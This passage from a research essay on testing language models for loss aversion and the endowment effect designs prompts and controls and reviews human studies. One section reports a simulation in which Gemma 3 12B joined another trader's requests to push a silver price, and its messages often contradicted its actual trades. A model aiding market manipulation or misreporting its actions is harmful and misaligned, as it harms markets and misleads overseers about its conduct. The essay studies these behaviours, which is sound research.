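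The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether people are loss averse or have incomplete preferences. People can normally keep a default, and when they can, both explanations predict an effect if only one of the two options dominates the default, but allow for no effect if both options dominate it. A version in which the default expires before people choose would be more informative.

### Attention instead of loss aversion

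A change in the old position might also affect the choice by drawing attention to one attribute. Bhatia and Golman (2018), in *Attention and Reference Dependence*, propose a model in which people value each attribute in the same way whatever their reference point, but pay more attention to attributes that the reference object has in abundance. The score of an option, apart from a constant that is the same for every option, is

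a₁(r₁)V₁(x₁) + a₂(r₂)V₂(x₂) + …

where V is the value of an attribute and a is the attention paid to it, which increases with r, the amount in the reference object.

In the simplest case, each visit has a value of 1, and the agent's attention to each kind of visit equals the number of those visits on the old pass. After the 7–1 pass, pass A scores 7 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 44 and pass B scores 7 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 20. After the 1–7 pass, the scores are reversed, and after the 1–1 pass, both passes score 8. The agent makes the same choices as it would under loss aversion, but without treating losses and gains differently.

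For Bhatia and Golman, a reference point is just an option that stands out, so nobody has to own it. They cite experiments by Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman in which drawing attention to a desirable item made people more likely to choose it, and drawing attention to an undesirable item made them less likely to choose it. A language model could easily behave in a similar way, because every word in a prompt can affect the probability of each answer. A prompt that mentions seven cinema visits might make the model more likely to choose the pass with more cinema visits, no matter who had the old pass.

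Masatlioglu and Uler's results are also hard to reconcile with the attention model, which predicts an effect even when both options dominate the default, as long as the default has more of one attribute than the other. However, Bhatia and Golman cite work by Herne in which extreme reference points, strong in one respect and weak in another, influenced choices more than balanced ones. This is a reason to use old passes such as 7–1 and 1–7 instead of 5–3 and 3–5 when testing a language model.

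Attributes that people want less of can separate attention from loss aversion. Suppose an agent's old weekly duties were 7 hours of cleaning and 1 hour of filing, which it dislikes equally. It has to choose between duties A (6 hours of cleaning and 2 of filing) and duties B (2 hours of cleaning and 6 of filing). If losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), duties A score +1 for the hour of cleaning saved and −2 for the extra hour of filing, or −1 in total. Duties B score +5 − 10 = −5, so a loss-averse agent chooses duties A. If paying more attention to cleaning instead makes the agent dislike it more, so that each hour of cleaning scores −7 and each hour of filing −1, duties A score −44 and duties B score −20, and the agent chooses duties B.

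Some of the evidence from people favors the attention explanation. Bhatia and Golman cite a 2007 study by Brenner and colleagues in which people were less likely to choose an undesirable item when it was their endowment.

A more extreme old position can also help distinguish the theories. If the expired pass covered 12 cinema visits instead of 7, pass A's lead over pass B would grow from 24 points to 44 under the attention model. Under the simplest form of loss aversion, it would stay at 4 points. With diminishing sensitivity and an exponent of 0.8, it would shrink from about 2.6 points to 1.6. The theories' scores aren't on the same scale, so the researcher should look only at whether the lead grows, shrinks or stays the same.

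### Adapting the test to a model

The job problem is well known, and a model has probably read about it and its results during training, so the researcher should write a new problem with the same structure. The passes will do:

> Last year, a random draw gave you a monthly pass for 7 cinema visits and 1 museum visit. The pass expired yesterday, and you cannot renew it or get another like it. You will now get one of two new passes. Both are free, and you cannot sell them or give them away. Pass 1 gives you 6 cinema visits and 2 museum visits a month. Pass 2 gives you 2 cinema visits and 6 museum visits a month. Which pass do you choose? Reply with 1 or 2.

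The random draw has the same purpose as the assigned training job. Without it, a model could infer that someone who had a cinema-heavy pass likes the cinema, and choose pass 1 for that reason.

The prompt also states that the model has had the old pass, because only expecting to get one may be too weak to set a reference point. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) varied only how likely people were to own a mug or a pen, and this did not reproduce Knetsch's endowment effect.

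The researcher changes only the opening paragraph to create the other versions:

| Version | Change to the opening paragraph | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite pass | 1 cinema visit and 7 museum visits | Moves the reference point |
| Poor pass | 1 cinema visit and 1 museum visit | Makes both new passes better in every respect, or as good |
| No pass | Leaves the paragraph out | Shows which pass the model chooses without a reference point |
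| Pass it can keep | Says that the pass is still valid, and the question allows the model to keep it | Tests for a habit of staying put |
| Somebody else's pass | Says that the draw gave the pass to Sam, a stranger | Tests whether mentioning the pass is enough |

The researcher should run the no-pass version first. If the model nearly always chooses the same pass, the researcher can add visits to the other pass until the answers are close to evenly split. The researcher should vary the order of the options, as in the previous test, and also try several wordings.

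The version with Sam is the mere-mention control. It should use the same numbers in the same order and say that Sam's pass expired yesterday, so that only the owner changes. The researcher runs it with both the 7–1 and the 1–7 pass and subtracts its effect from the effect found when the pass belonged to the model.

Suppose the model chooses the cinema-heavy new pass 80% of the time after losing a 7–1 pass and 30% of the time after losing a 1–7 pass, a difference of 50 percentage points. When the lost pass is Sam's, the model chooses it 65% and 45% of the time, a difference of 20 points. Mentioning the pass then accounts for 20 of the 50 points, and the other 30 depend on whose pass it was. If the difference were also 50 points with Sam's passes, there would be no evidence of loss aversion, but an experimenter who skipped this control would have reported a large effect.

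The control may not remove all of the effect of attention. A model might pay more attention to numbers after the word "you" than to numbers about a stranger, so attention could still explain part of the remaining 30 points. But if the model's choices in the cleaning and filing version stay close to its old duties even when it dislikes both tasks, extra attention isn't a good explanation.

The researcher can also check whether the old pass serves as the reference point. *An Approach to Testing Reference Points* (Rees-Jones and Wang, 2022) uses the fact that, under prospect theory, an increase in payoffs has no effect if the reference point rises by the same amount. In our example, the researcher can add two cinema visits to the old pass and to both new ones. The old pass becomes 9–1 and the new ones 8–2 and 4–6. Every gain and loss stays the same, so the choices should too. If they change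 a lot, the model is responding to something other than gains and losses from the old pass. If they stay the same, the old pass still may not be the reference point, because a model that ignored it could also make the same choices.

### Can the old position settle an undecided choice?

A defender of incomplete preferences can object that a reversal doesn't rule them out. An agent that can't rank the new passes still has to pick one, and the old pass may influence which one it picks. For instance, it may pick the cinema-heavy pass because it is used to going to the cinema. Its ranking would remain fixed and incomplete, and only how it chooses between passes it can't rank would depend on the old pass.

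This objection is right about forced choices. Suppose again that a cinema visit may be worth anything from half a museum visit to two museum visits. The agent then can't rank pass A against a pass with 2 cinema visits and between 4 and 10 museum visits. If it always settles such choices by picking the new pass more similar to its old one, it will switch away from pass A at 10 museum visits if its old pass was cinema-heavy and at 4 if it was museum-heavy. An agent with a λ of 2 would switch at the same points.

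The researcher can tell the two apart by adding an opt-out. To do this, they replace the last line of the prompt with the four answers from the previous test, one of which is "I don't know how I rank the two options." The table shows how many museum visits pass B must include before each agent would switch to it from pass A.

| Expired pass | Loss aversion, λ = 2 | Incomplete preferences, with an opt-out | Incomplete preferences, completed by caution |
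|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cinema, 1 museum | At 10 | Undecided from 4 to 10 | At 10 |
| 1 cinema, 7 museum | At 4 | Undecided from 4 to 10 | At 4 |
| 1 cinema, 1 museum | At 6 | Undecided from 4 to 10 | At 4 |

A loss-averse agent has a definite ranking after each expired pass, so it has no reason to opt out except at the switching point. The agent in the middle column opts out over the same range whatever its old pass was. If a model's forced choices follow the old pass but its opt-outs stay in the same range, it probably has incomplete preferences and uses the old pass only to choose between options it doesn't rank. If the old pass turns opt-outs into definite rankings, the ranking itself depends on the reference point.

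A cautious agent with incomplete preferences is harder to distinguish from a loss-averse one. The agent in the last column follows the cautious rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, which counts each change from the old pass at its lowest value in museum visits. When the old pass is the 7–1 pass, the original pass A scores −1 and pass B scores −5, as they do under loss aversion. This agent never needs to opt out, and its choice reverses when the old pass changes. A reversal is therefore strong evidence against a fixed ranking with a habit of staying put, but not against every kind of incomplete preferences.

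The poor pass can help identify caution. When both new passes offer only gains, the loss-averse agent switches at 6 museum visits, between its other two switching points. The cautious agent switches at 4, because it gives cinema visits their lowest value whenever it gains them. However, this comparison assumes λ is the same for both kinds of visit. O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that Tversky and Kahneman's version allows λ to differ between attributes, while Kőszegi and Rabin's later version uses a single λ for all of them. If λ is 4 for cinema visits and 1 for museum visits, and a gained cinema visit is worth half a museum visit, the loss-averse agent switches at 10, 4 and 4, just as the cautious agent does. The researcher would then need the coin-toss gamble described earlier, because choices between passes can't separate caution from loss aversion that differs between attributes.

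## Changing ownership, the default and the stakes

The last two tests removed ownership. Another approach is to keep it but separate it from what usually comes with it. A person selling a mug normally owns it, has it at hand, bargains as a seller and will keep it by doing nothing. A researcher can change these conditions one at a time to find out which one affects a model's prices. Under loss aversion, the endowment effect depends on what an agent counts as its own, while under the rule of staying put it depends on what happens if the agent does nothing.

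### A sale that goes ahead unless the model refuses

Suppose again that an agent won't sell a mug for less than $5 or buy one for more than $2. The table shows what it does at a price of $3.50 in four versions, which vary ownership and the default (the outcome if the agent does nothing).

| Version | Loss aversion, counted from what it owns | Incomplete preferences, keeping the default |
|---|---|---|
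| Owns a mug and keeps it unless it sells | Keeps the mug | Keeps the mug |
| Owns a mug, and the sale goes ahead unless it refuses | Refuses the sale | Lets the sale go ahead |
| Owns no mug and gets none unless it buys | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| Owns no mug, and the purchase goes ahead unless it refuses | Refuses the purchase | Lets the purchase go ahead |

When the researcher reverses the default, the loss-averse agent's selling price stays at $5 and its buying price at $2. The agent with incomplete preferences now lets any sale above $2 and any purchase below $5 go ahead, so its selling price is $2 and its buying price is $5. If a model shows an ordinary endowment effect under the usual default and the opposite gap under the reversed one, it is following the default.

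This doesn't quite rule out loss aversion, because a loss-averse agent whose reference point is the sale it expects also lets the sale go ahead. The researcher can tell the two explanations apart by asking the agent to rank the options instead of act, using the four answers from the earlier test. The agent with incomplete preferences answers "I don't know" at prices from $2 to $5 under both defaults. The loss-averse agent ranks the mug higher under one default and the $3.50 higher under the other.

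A model that has to answer A or B can't do nothing. A model that can call functions can, because it may finish its work without touching the offer:

> You own a white ceramic coffee mug. When this session ends, the system will sell it for $3.50 and add the money to your balance. To stop the sale, call the function cancel_sale. This is free, and you may decide either way. Your task in this session is to sort the ten messages below by date.

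In the mirror version, the system keeps the mug unless the model calls a function to sell it. When the sale is the default, a model might overlook it, so the researcher should include some absurd prices. If the model does nothing to stop a sale at five cents, its inaction at $3.50 isn't evidence about its preferences.

Charging the agent to keep its mug also changes the default, because the agent now loses the mug if it does nothing. In *The Endowment Effect*, Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020) gave people an object, asked how much they would pay to keep it, and compared their answers with those of ordinary buyers and sellers. In our example, a loss-averse agent would pay up to $3.16 to keep the mug if it counts the payment as a loss, and up to $5 if it doesn't. Both are more than the $2 it would pay as a buyer. An agent that keeps the default would pay only $2. Smitizsky and colleagues found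 no evidence of loss aversion across the three groups, and they attribute the endowment effect to strategic pricing by buyers and sellers. A model trained on a lot of haggling could easily price the same way.

### Held, given or bought

Owning something is also different from having it at hand. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, varied the two separately with 99 students in Singapore. Some had a chocolate bar on their desk for up to half an hour while they did an unrelated task, and the others only saw one afterwards. The experimenters then told some students in each group that they owned a bar and could exchange it for money, and told the rest that they could choose between a bar and money. A second experiment with 96 students used a mug, and possession lasted only a minute or two. The table gives average values in Singapore dollars.

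| | Chocolate bar | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| Had it at hand | 1.72 | 3.84 |
| Did not have it at hand | 1.35 | 3.00 |
| Told that they owned it | 1.60 | 3.58 |
| Not told that they owned it | 1.47 | 3.30 |

Having the item at hand raised its value in both experiments, but being told about ownership had no significant effect in either. Having it at hand also made students feel more strongly that the item was theirs, and this feeling predicted the price they put on it. Reb and Connolly suggest that the feeling moves the reference point, so their result is compatible with loss aversion. *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?* reports that touching an item can raise its value even to a buyer who doesn't own it.

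A model can't touch anything, so a prompt that says "you own a mug" gives it only ownership, the factor that had the least effect in people. If such a prompt has no effect, the manipulation may have been too weak. An item that the model has used over many steps of a task, such as notes it has written or a software tool it has been working with, would be closer to possession.

The researcher can also say that the mug belongs to Sam, who has left the decision to the model and will get either the mug or the money. The mug stays with Sam unless the model sells it. An agent that keeps the default should still ask for $5. A loss-averse agent that counts only its own losses should sell for anything above $3.16. But a model may take extra care with other people's property, which would raise its selling price for a third reason. Having the model buy a mug for Sam helps check for this, because care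 with Sam's money should also lower the price the model is willing to pay.

Whether the mug was a gift or a purchase shouldn't matter to either agent unless it learns something else from the difference, which it usually does. A model that bought its mug for $4 has presumably judged it to be worth at least that much, and may also treat $4 as the fair price. Both versions of the prompt should therefore mention the same shop price, and in the purchase version someone else should have chosen the mug. The two extra selling prompts that Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B changed more than how the mug was acquired, so we can't say which difference affected the selling price.

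Reb and Connolly also cite evidence from Novemsky and Kahneman that people show no loss aversion for goods they hold in order to trade. A prompt that makes the model a shopkeeper may therefore remove the endowment effect by removing loss aversion. It may equally do so by removing incomparability, because goods held only for sale can be valued at their selling price.

### Buyers who already own a mug

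Sellers are nearly always owners, so a high selling price could come from owning the thing or from having to part with it. Morewedge, Shu and colleagues (*Bad riddance or good rubbish?*, 2009) separated these explanations by adding buyers who already owned a mug identical to the one for sale. The prices below come from Shu's working paper on this research, *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?*, which describes an experiment with 90 students.

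| Group | Choice | Average value per mug |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | A mug or cash | $2.47 |
| Sellers | Keep their mug or take cash | $4.26 |
| Owners | A second mug or cash | $4.52 |
| Buyers of a pair | Two mugs or cash | $2.22 |

Although Shu calls the first group buyers, they gave up no money, so they match the "choosers" in the experiments by Kahneman and colleagues. The owners faced the same choice. They gained something whichever option they took, so λ drops out, and neither option was the status quo. Both explanations therefore predict that owners will value a second mug at about $2.47, or a little less if one mug is enough. Instead, the owners valued the second mug as highly as sellers valued the mug they had. Wanting a pair doesn't explain this either, since people who were offered two mugs valued them at only $2.22 each.

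In a second experiment, 78 students chose between a mug and cash on behalf of a future participant, who would be either a buyer or a seller. Students who had been given a mug of their own valued the other person's mug at $4.61 on average, against $3.56 for students without one. Valuations did not differ significantly between students choosing for buyers and those choosing for sellers. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that ownership, not loss aversion, causes the endowment effect in the usual experiments. On their account, people value what they own because they associate it with themselves.

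That conclusion is a strong one to draw from groups of about 20 people. The ratings are also hard to reconcile. Owners in the first experiment liked the mug more than buyers did, as the ownership account implies, but in the second experiment owners and non-owners gave similar ratings and differed only in the prices they gave. Shu also discusses work by Johnson and colleagues, who changed the order in which people thought of reasons for and against a trade. Changing the order could produce the price gap without ownership and remove it with ownership.

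Sellers who own several of the same thing pose another difficulty. *The Effect of Giving It All Up on Valuation* reports, from three experiments, that the endowment effect doesn't appear when sellers keep part of what they own. In the simple forms of the two explanations used here, an agent that sells one of its three mugs should still ask for $5, whether it is loss averse or stays put because its preferences are incomplete. The ownership account has just as much trouble with the result, because someone who keeps two mugs is still an owner. A 2013 review by Marzilli Ericson and Fuster, *The Endowment Effect*, covers such psychological alternatives and still concludes that loss aversion is the leading explanation.

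A researcher testing a model can run the four groups in the table as four prompts and add a fifth, in which the model owns three mugs and may sell one. Suppose the model won't sell its only mug for less than $5, but when it owns no mug, it chooses cash over a mug if the cash is more than $3.16. If a model that already owns one mug also needs $5 to choose cash over a second, ownership itself has raised the mug's value, and the price gap isn't evidence for either main explanation. If it chooses cash over the second mug at anything above $3.16, the higher selling price has to do with giving up the first mug.

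### An identical mug and a dollar

A swap can detect several of these other causes at once. The model owns a mug, and the researcher offers an identical new mug plus $1 in exchange. A model that is loss-averse and counts losses by attribute accepts, because it ends up with the same number of mugs and an extra dollar. A model with incomplete preferences also accepts, because the extra dollar is an improvement under every one of its utility functions.

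An agent that counts losses by whole item treats the two mugs as separate goods, like the mug and the chocolate bar earlier. It needs more than $1.84 on top of the other mug to trade, so it refuses when offered only a dollar. A model might also refuse because it is attached to the old mug, or because it follows the default whatever the offer. To test for default-following, the offer can be repeated as a swap that happens unless the model refuses it. A model that follows the default will then let the swap happen, while a model with either of the other motives will still refuse.

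| Cause | Identical mug plus $1 | The same swap, unless it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion counted by attribute | Swaps | Lets it happen |
| Incomplete preferences | Swaps | Lets it happen |
| Loss aversion counted by whole item | Refuses | Refuses |
| Attachment worth more than $1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Following the default whatever the offer | Refuses | Lets it happen |

Two further versions help to separate attachment from a tendency to count each item given up as a separate loss. Attachment should be stronger if the model has had the mug for ten years instead of ten minutes, and Shu cites research in which people valued things more the longer they had owned them. Attachment should vanish if the researcher offers a $5 note plus a dollar for the model's own $5 note. A model that refuses even this is probably counting each object as a separate loss, or hasn't understood the offer.

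Most people accept such swaps. In *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1996), over 90% of students who had received a pen agreed to exchange it for another pen and a small bonus. With lottery tickets, fewer than half agreed. Control experiments showed that the students didn't think their own ticket was more likely to win and weren't worried that it might win for somebody else. Mugs or pens are better for this check than lottery tickets, which are a poor choice because two tickets with the same odds can still turn out differently.

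A small bonus affects whether people will trade an item for an identical one. Gal cites experiments by Chapman in which most people made this trade, but only when she offered them a nickel. His own experiment with quarters offered no bonus, and most people kept their coin. He argues that loss aversion can't explain this refusal, because its defenders agree that exchanging identical things involves no loss.

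Gal then argues that inertia alone can explain the whole endowment effect. People act only when they have a motive, and an equally good alternative doesn't give them one. Exact ties would be too rare to matter, but vague preferences leave people without a motive far more often. Loss aversion is then unnecessary as an explanation, and Gal compares it to the ether that physicists dropped after Einstein.

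This shows that inertia, like loss aversion, could produce refusals to trade. Inertia doesn't explain the job problem, in which the old job affected people's choices even though nobody could keep it. The argument from motives also applies poorly to a model that has to answer A or B, since "keep" and "swap" take it the same effort. If such a model tends to keep what it has, it probably learned to do so from text, and the label-moving tests showed that some models have learned the opposite.

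### Multiplying the stakes

A model might pass the swap test but still have a minimum selling price of $5 for a mug and a maximum buying price of $2. A fixed penalty for acting could explain this gap. If the mug is worth $3.50 to the model and every trade carries a penalty equivalent to $1.50, the model sells at $5 and buys at $2.

Raising the quantities separates a fixed cost from the two main explanations. When both explanations are linear, selling ten mugs instead of one multiplies every gain and loss by ten, so both prices rise tenfold and their ratio stays the same, while the fixed cost remains $1.50.

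| Mugs traded at once | Either explanation: WTA, WTP | Ratio | Fixed cost: WTA, WTP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5, $2 | 2.50 | $5, $2 | 2.50 |
| 10 | $50, $20 | 2.50 | $36.50, $33.50 | 1.09 |
| 100 | $500, $200 | 2.50 | $351.50, $348.50 | 1.01 |

A hundred mugs aren't really worth a hundred times as much as one, but this matters less than it seems. Suppose the value of k mugs grows as k^a and the value of money x as x^b, for both gains and losses. If U is the value of one mug, a loss-averse agent's prices satisfy

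- WTA^b = λUk^a
- WTP^b = Uk^a/λ

The ratio of the two prices is λ^(2/b), which does not depend on k. With incomplete preferences, the ratio is also independent of k if every utility function discounts extra mugs at the same rate. So a researcher can use the ratio even when prices grow more slowly than quantities.

Both kinds of gap can occur together, and in the linear case, measuring the total gap for two different numbers of mugs is enough to separate them. Suppose WTA exceeds WTP by $3 for one mug and by $21 for ten. If g is the gap per mug and c is the cost of one trade, then g + 2c = 3 and 10g + 2c = 21, so g = 2 and c = 0.50. Loss aversion or incompleteness would then have to explain $2 of the $3 gap for one mug.

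A constant ratio doesn't always rule out a habit of refusing trades. If a model leans toward the answer that means no trade, and its willingness to trade depends on the price as a percentage of the object's value, the lean shifts the buying and selling prices by fixed percentages, so their ratio is the same at every scale. Vouchers with a stated cash value are a good check, because this lean would produce a gap between the two prices for them as well. Kahneman and colleagues used vouchers for the same purpose.

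The ratio could also fall without a fixed cost, because a model might reason more carefully about a sale of 100 mugs than about a sale of one and settle on a narrower range of values. A gap that stays the same in dollars as the number of mugs grows is better evidence of a fixed cost.

We can't distinguish loss aversion from incompleteness by scaling the stakes, because the ratio stays constant under both. To do that, we need to measure how the model weighs losses outside the trade.

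### Does loss aversion in bets predict the price gap?

A researcher can offer the model a series of bets with an even chance of winning or losing and find r, the number of dollars it must stand to win for each dollar it might lose before it accepts. In the simplest case, r equals λ. If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, r should predict the ratio of WTA to WTP.

*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematics for lottery tickets that have equal chances of paying a prize or nothing. It covers a model by Kőszegi and Rabin, in which the reference point is itself a lottery, and third-generation prospect theory, which compares the ticket's payout with the price in each outcome.

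| Theory | r | WTA/WTP for the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Kőszegi and Rabin, with utility linear in money | (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) | (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) |
| Third-generation prospect theory | λ^(1/β) | λ^(1/β) |

Here η is the weight on gains and losses relative to the ordinary value of money, and β is the exponent that sets the curvature. The two columns are the same, so the researcher can compare r with the price ratio without estimating η, β or λ. If the model instead treats the ticket as an ordinary good and the payment as a loss, the price ratio should be r². A model that will risk losing $10 only if it could win at least $15 should therefore have a price ratio of 1.5 in the first case and 2.25 in the second.

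Chapman and colleagues tested the link in four surveys of representative samples of US adults. Two thousand people took part in 2015, and 1,465 of them answered again about six months later. The other two surveys, in 2016 and 2020, each had a new sample of 1,000. Everyone stated a buying price and a selling price for each of two lottery tickets, and the researchers paid people according to some of their choices, picked at random. One ticket offered a 50% chance of winning 10,000 points, worth about $10.

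On average, people wanted 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. The median ratio of WTA to WTP was 1.18, and the mean was 2.07. The endowment effect was positive for 58% of people and negative for 30%, though the negative share could be as low as 15% after allowing for the gaps between prices on the list.

The surveys measured loss aversion in three ways, and each measure classed about half of people as loss averse. The table shows how strongly each measure predicted the endowment effect, after controlling for ordinary risk aversion. If the endowment effect comes from loss aversion, these numbers should be clearly positive.

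| Measure of loss aversion | People | Coefficient for WTA/WTP | Coefficient for WTA − WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ estimated from ten choices fitted to the person | 3,000 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Loss that a fixed win just makes up for | 1,000 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sure amount as good as an even bet | 2,000 | −0.21 | −0.12 |

The first four numbers are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the last two have the wrong sign. Noise is unlikely to explain these results. People answered two versions of most questions, their answers to the two versions correlated at 0.64 to 0.83, and the researchers used the pairs to correct for random error. They still found no link after excluding people who had failed attention checks or rushed through the survey.

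The negative results for the third measure probably come from the form of the question. In a price list, one option stays fixed while the other changes from row to row, and people seem to treat the fixed option as something they already have. The third measure fixes the bet and varies the sure amount, so it resembles a question about selling. Selling prices correlated with answers to other questions of this form, by up to 0.66 in absolute value, while buying prices correlated with answers to questions that fixed a sum of money and varied the lottery. Anyone measuring λ in a model should therefore present the bets in more than one form.

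People's buying prices were also almost unrelated to their selling prices, with a correlation of −0.11 after correcting for error. If λ were the main difference between people, those with high selling prices should have had distinctly low buying prices, at least under third-generation prospect theory. Chapman and colleagues note that incomplete preferences with inertia can accommodate the result, because the top and bottom of a person's range need not be related. This is only weak support for incomplete preferences, because the surveys didn't let people say they were undecided, and the rule of staying put can't explain the people who sold for less than they would pay.

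Some studies have found evidence of a positive link between loss aversion and the endowment effect. Dean and Ortoleva (2019) found one among students at Brown University. Chapman and colleagues found a hint of one among people with the top 5% of scores on their intelligence test, though only 47 of them had answered the relevant questions, and a partial one among students at the University of Pittsburgh. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022) found a significant link for a physical object in Germany, outside a student sample. But Fehr and Kübler did not find one in a representative German sample, using a measure based on exchanges. Across 150 combinations of subgroups and measures, Chapman and colleagues found 6 significant positive coefficients and 20 significant negative ones.

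A defender of loss aversion can reply that people weigh the certain loss of a mug differently from a possible loss of money. If each kind of loss has its own λ, a λ measured from bets needn't predict the price of a mug. Chapman and colleagues accept this point for physical goods, which is the main reason they used tickets that pay money. For the tickets, the defender would have to claim that money has one λ in bets and another in sales. That may be true, but then evidence for the theory can't come from bets either.

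A researcher can answer the reply by offering bets in the good itself. Suppose a model owns 100 cinema tickets and is offered an even chance of winning some more or losing 10. If the model is loss-averse, with a λ of 1.58 for cinema tickets, it should reject the bet unless it could win at least 16. If it just can't rank cinema tickets against money, it should accept the bet even if it could win only 11, because that is an improvement whatever a ticket is worth. The model should start with a large stock of tickets, so that gaining or losing ten hardly changes the value of each.

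Inertia can also affect responses to bets, since refusing a bet usually means keeping the status quo. Gal asked 133 students how large a possible win they would need to accept a 50% chance of losing $100. The median answer was $500, which would imply a λ of 5, and fewer than 2% would take an even bet. The same students also divided $100 between a safe investment that paid 3% and one that would either double their money or lose it, and 78% put at least some of the money into the risky option. The sums were hypothetical, and the two tasks aren't strictly comparable because dividing the money lets people take a smaller risk. Still, the results are a good reason to include bets that the model can't decline.

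For example, the researcher can offer a choice between two coin tosses:

- win $10 or lose $5
- win $20 or lose $12

An agent that follows expected value takes the second toss, which is worth $4 on average against $2.50 for the first. An agent with a λ of 1.58 takes the first, because the second is worth only half as much to it. Ordinary caution also favors the first. To check for this, the researcher adds $12 to every outcome, so that neither toss can lose money. A loss-averse agent should then switch to the second toss, while a merely cautious one may stay with the first.

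Suppose these bets give a λ of 1.1 and the model's WTA is 2.5 times its WTP. Loss aversion then accounts for a ratio of at most 1.21, and incomplete preferences or some other cause must account for the remaining factor of about 2.1. The thinking models described earlier had a λ near 1 and a reversed gap, so by this comparison their gap must come entirely from other causes. A single model gives only one λ and one ratio, so a researcher would need many models, or a way to change λ within one, to look for a link like the one Chapman and colleagues sought in people.

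### Stakes that the model can see

The people in these surveys got real money, but in most tests a model only answers a question about an imaginary mug. It may answer differently when its choice has an effect. The effect can be limited to a simulation, as long as the model acts in it and later sees the result.

Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, ran a test of this kind on loss and gain wording. Gemma 3 12B traded silver for a bank in a simulated market built from the transcripts of a real court case. In each run, a trader at another bank asked it six times to help push the price. The model's orders moved the price, and it saw its position and its profit or loss in regular updates. The other trader's wording varied. In the first request, for example, the loss version added "If it stays up here, we're both underwater" and the gain version added "If it drops, we both come out ahead."

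| Wording | Gemma 3 12B traded as asked | Ministral 3 14B traded as asked |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 27% |
| Loss | 25% | 23% |
| Gain | 10% | 20% |

In ten runs per wording with Gemma, the loss wording clearly raised cooperation above the neutral level (p = 0.007), but the gain wording did not. In five runs per wording with Ministral, neither wording had a clear effect.

The Gemma result looks like loss aversion. Inertia wouldn't produce it, because the model had to place an order to cooperate. But the result doesn't measure λ, because the experiment never varied the amount at stake. The model may also have responded to the loss wording as a factual claim or as social pressure. In one run with a related wording that combined losses with blame, the update containing the first request showed that the model had no position and had lost nothing, so it had no loss of its own to avoid, whatever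 the other trader wrote. Most of the cooperation came at the first two requests, but every run made the requests in the same order, so we can't tell whether the effect faded or the later requests were harder to join.

The model's messages were a poor guide to its trades. Under the loss wording, it agreed to 20 of the 60 requests in its messages and made the requested trade on 15, but it did both on only 2. A stated selling price of $5 is therefore weak evidence that a model would turn down $4. Researchers testing for the endowment effect should let the model trade, update its balance and show it what it now owns.

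More realistic stakes leave room for incomparability only if the consequences are real and still hard to compare. Suppose an agent can exchange some of the limited web searches it needs for its work for extra running time. If both matter only for finishing the task, a capable model can work out what each is worth, much as it could with vouchers that have a stated value. The researcher could instead assign the model one of two quite different pieces of work, offer to exchange it for the other, and then have the model do whichever one it ends up with.

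## Telling preferences from sampling noise and wording effects

Suppose a model that owns nothing chooses between a mug and $3.50 in 100 separate conversations, and takes the money in 50 of them. The model could split its choices this way because it can't rank the two, because it has a definite value for the mug but makes random errors around it, or because it responds to the order of the options.

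### One curve with several explanations

Take a model with incomplete preferences, for which a mug is worth anywhere from $2 to $5. When it has to choose, it draws an exchange rate evenly from that range and goes by the draw. It takes an offer of p dollars whenever the draw is below p, so its share of answers for the money is

(p − 2)/3

This share is 17% at $2.50, 50% at $3.50 and 83% at $4.50. A model with complete preferences would produce the same curve if it valued the mug at $3.50 but misjudged this value by up to $1.50 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A sweetener doesn't distinguish the two models either, because adding 25 cents to the money raises the share by 8 points in both.

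If the rate at which a model takes the money over a mug climbs from 0% to 100% as the price rises, some pattern of errors around a single value can reproduce the curve, even if it has a flat stretch. Suppose the model takes the money half the time at every price from $2 to $5. It may be undecided and picking at random. It could also have a single value for the mug, with errors that lead it to act as if the mug were worth about $2 half the time and about $5 the other half. Or it could always pick the first option at these prices, which would give the same result when the researcher averaged over both orders.

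*Time will tell* (2018) points out that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. For people, response times can take the place of that assumption. They are little help with a model that answers in a single token, because the model does about the same amount of computation for every offer.

### Answer probabilities as random utility

Economists often describe noisy choices with a random utility model, in which the chooser adds a random error to the utility of each option and takes the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that language models turn scores into answers in exactly this way. If option i has the score uᵢ, sampling at temperature T gives the same probabilities as choosing the option with the highest

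uᵢ + Tεᵢ

where each εᵢ is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but a researcher can read the scores of an open-weight model directly.

The score a model gives the letter A depends on the letter itself, its position and the wording around it, as well as on any value the model places on the option. When a model answers with one token, the only random step is the draw of that token, so the model can't have first drawn a random exchange rate between the mug and money. A thinking model can do something closer to that because it samples its reasoning before it answers. It may value the mug at $3 in one chain of reasoning and at $4 in another.

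*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes random errors added to a fixed utility from a utility function that is itself random. Offering a model either a mug or the same mug plus 25 cents can tell these apart. If only its exchange rate between mugs and money varies, the model always takes the extra 25 cents, which is better at every rate. If each option gets its own error, and the errors make choices between the mug and money vary about as much as the random exchange rate does, the model takes the extra 25 cents only about 63% of the time. Always taking the 25 cents doesn't establish incomplete preferences, since a model with one noisy estimate of the mug's value would do the same.

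### Twelve models and their portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation of two investment portfolios, and the model had to choose one by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first.

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it. The models were also largely transitive. When two choices implied a third, 11 of the models made the implied choice at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku made it 86% of the time.

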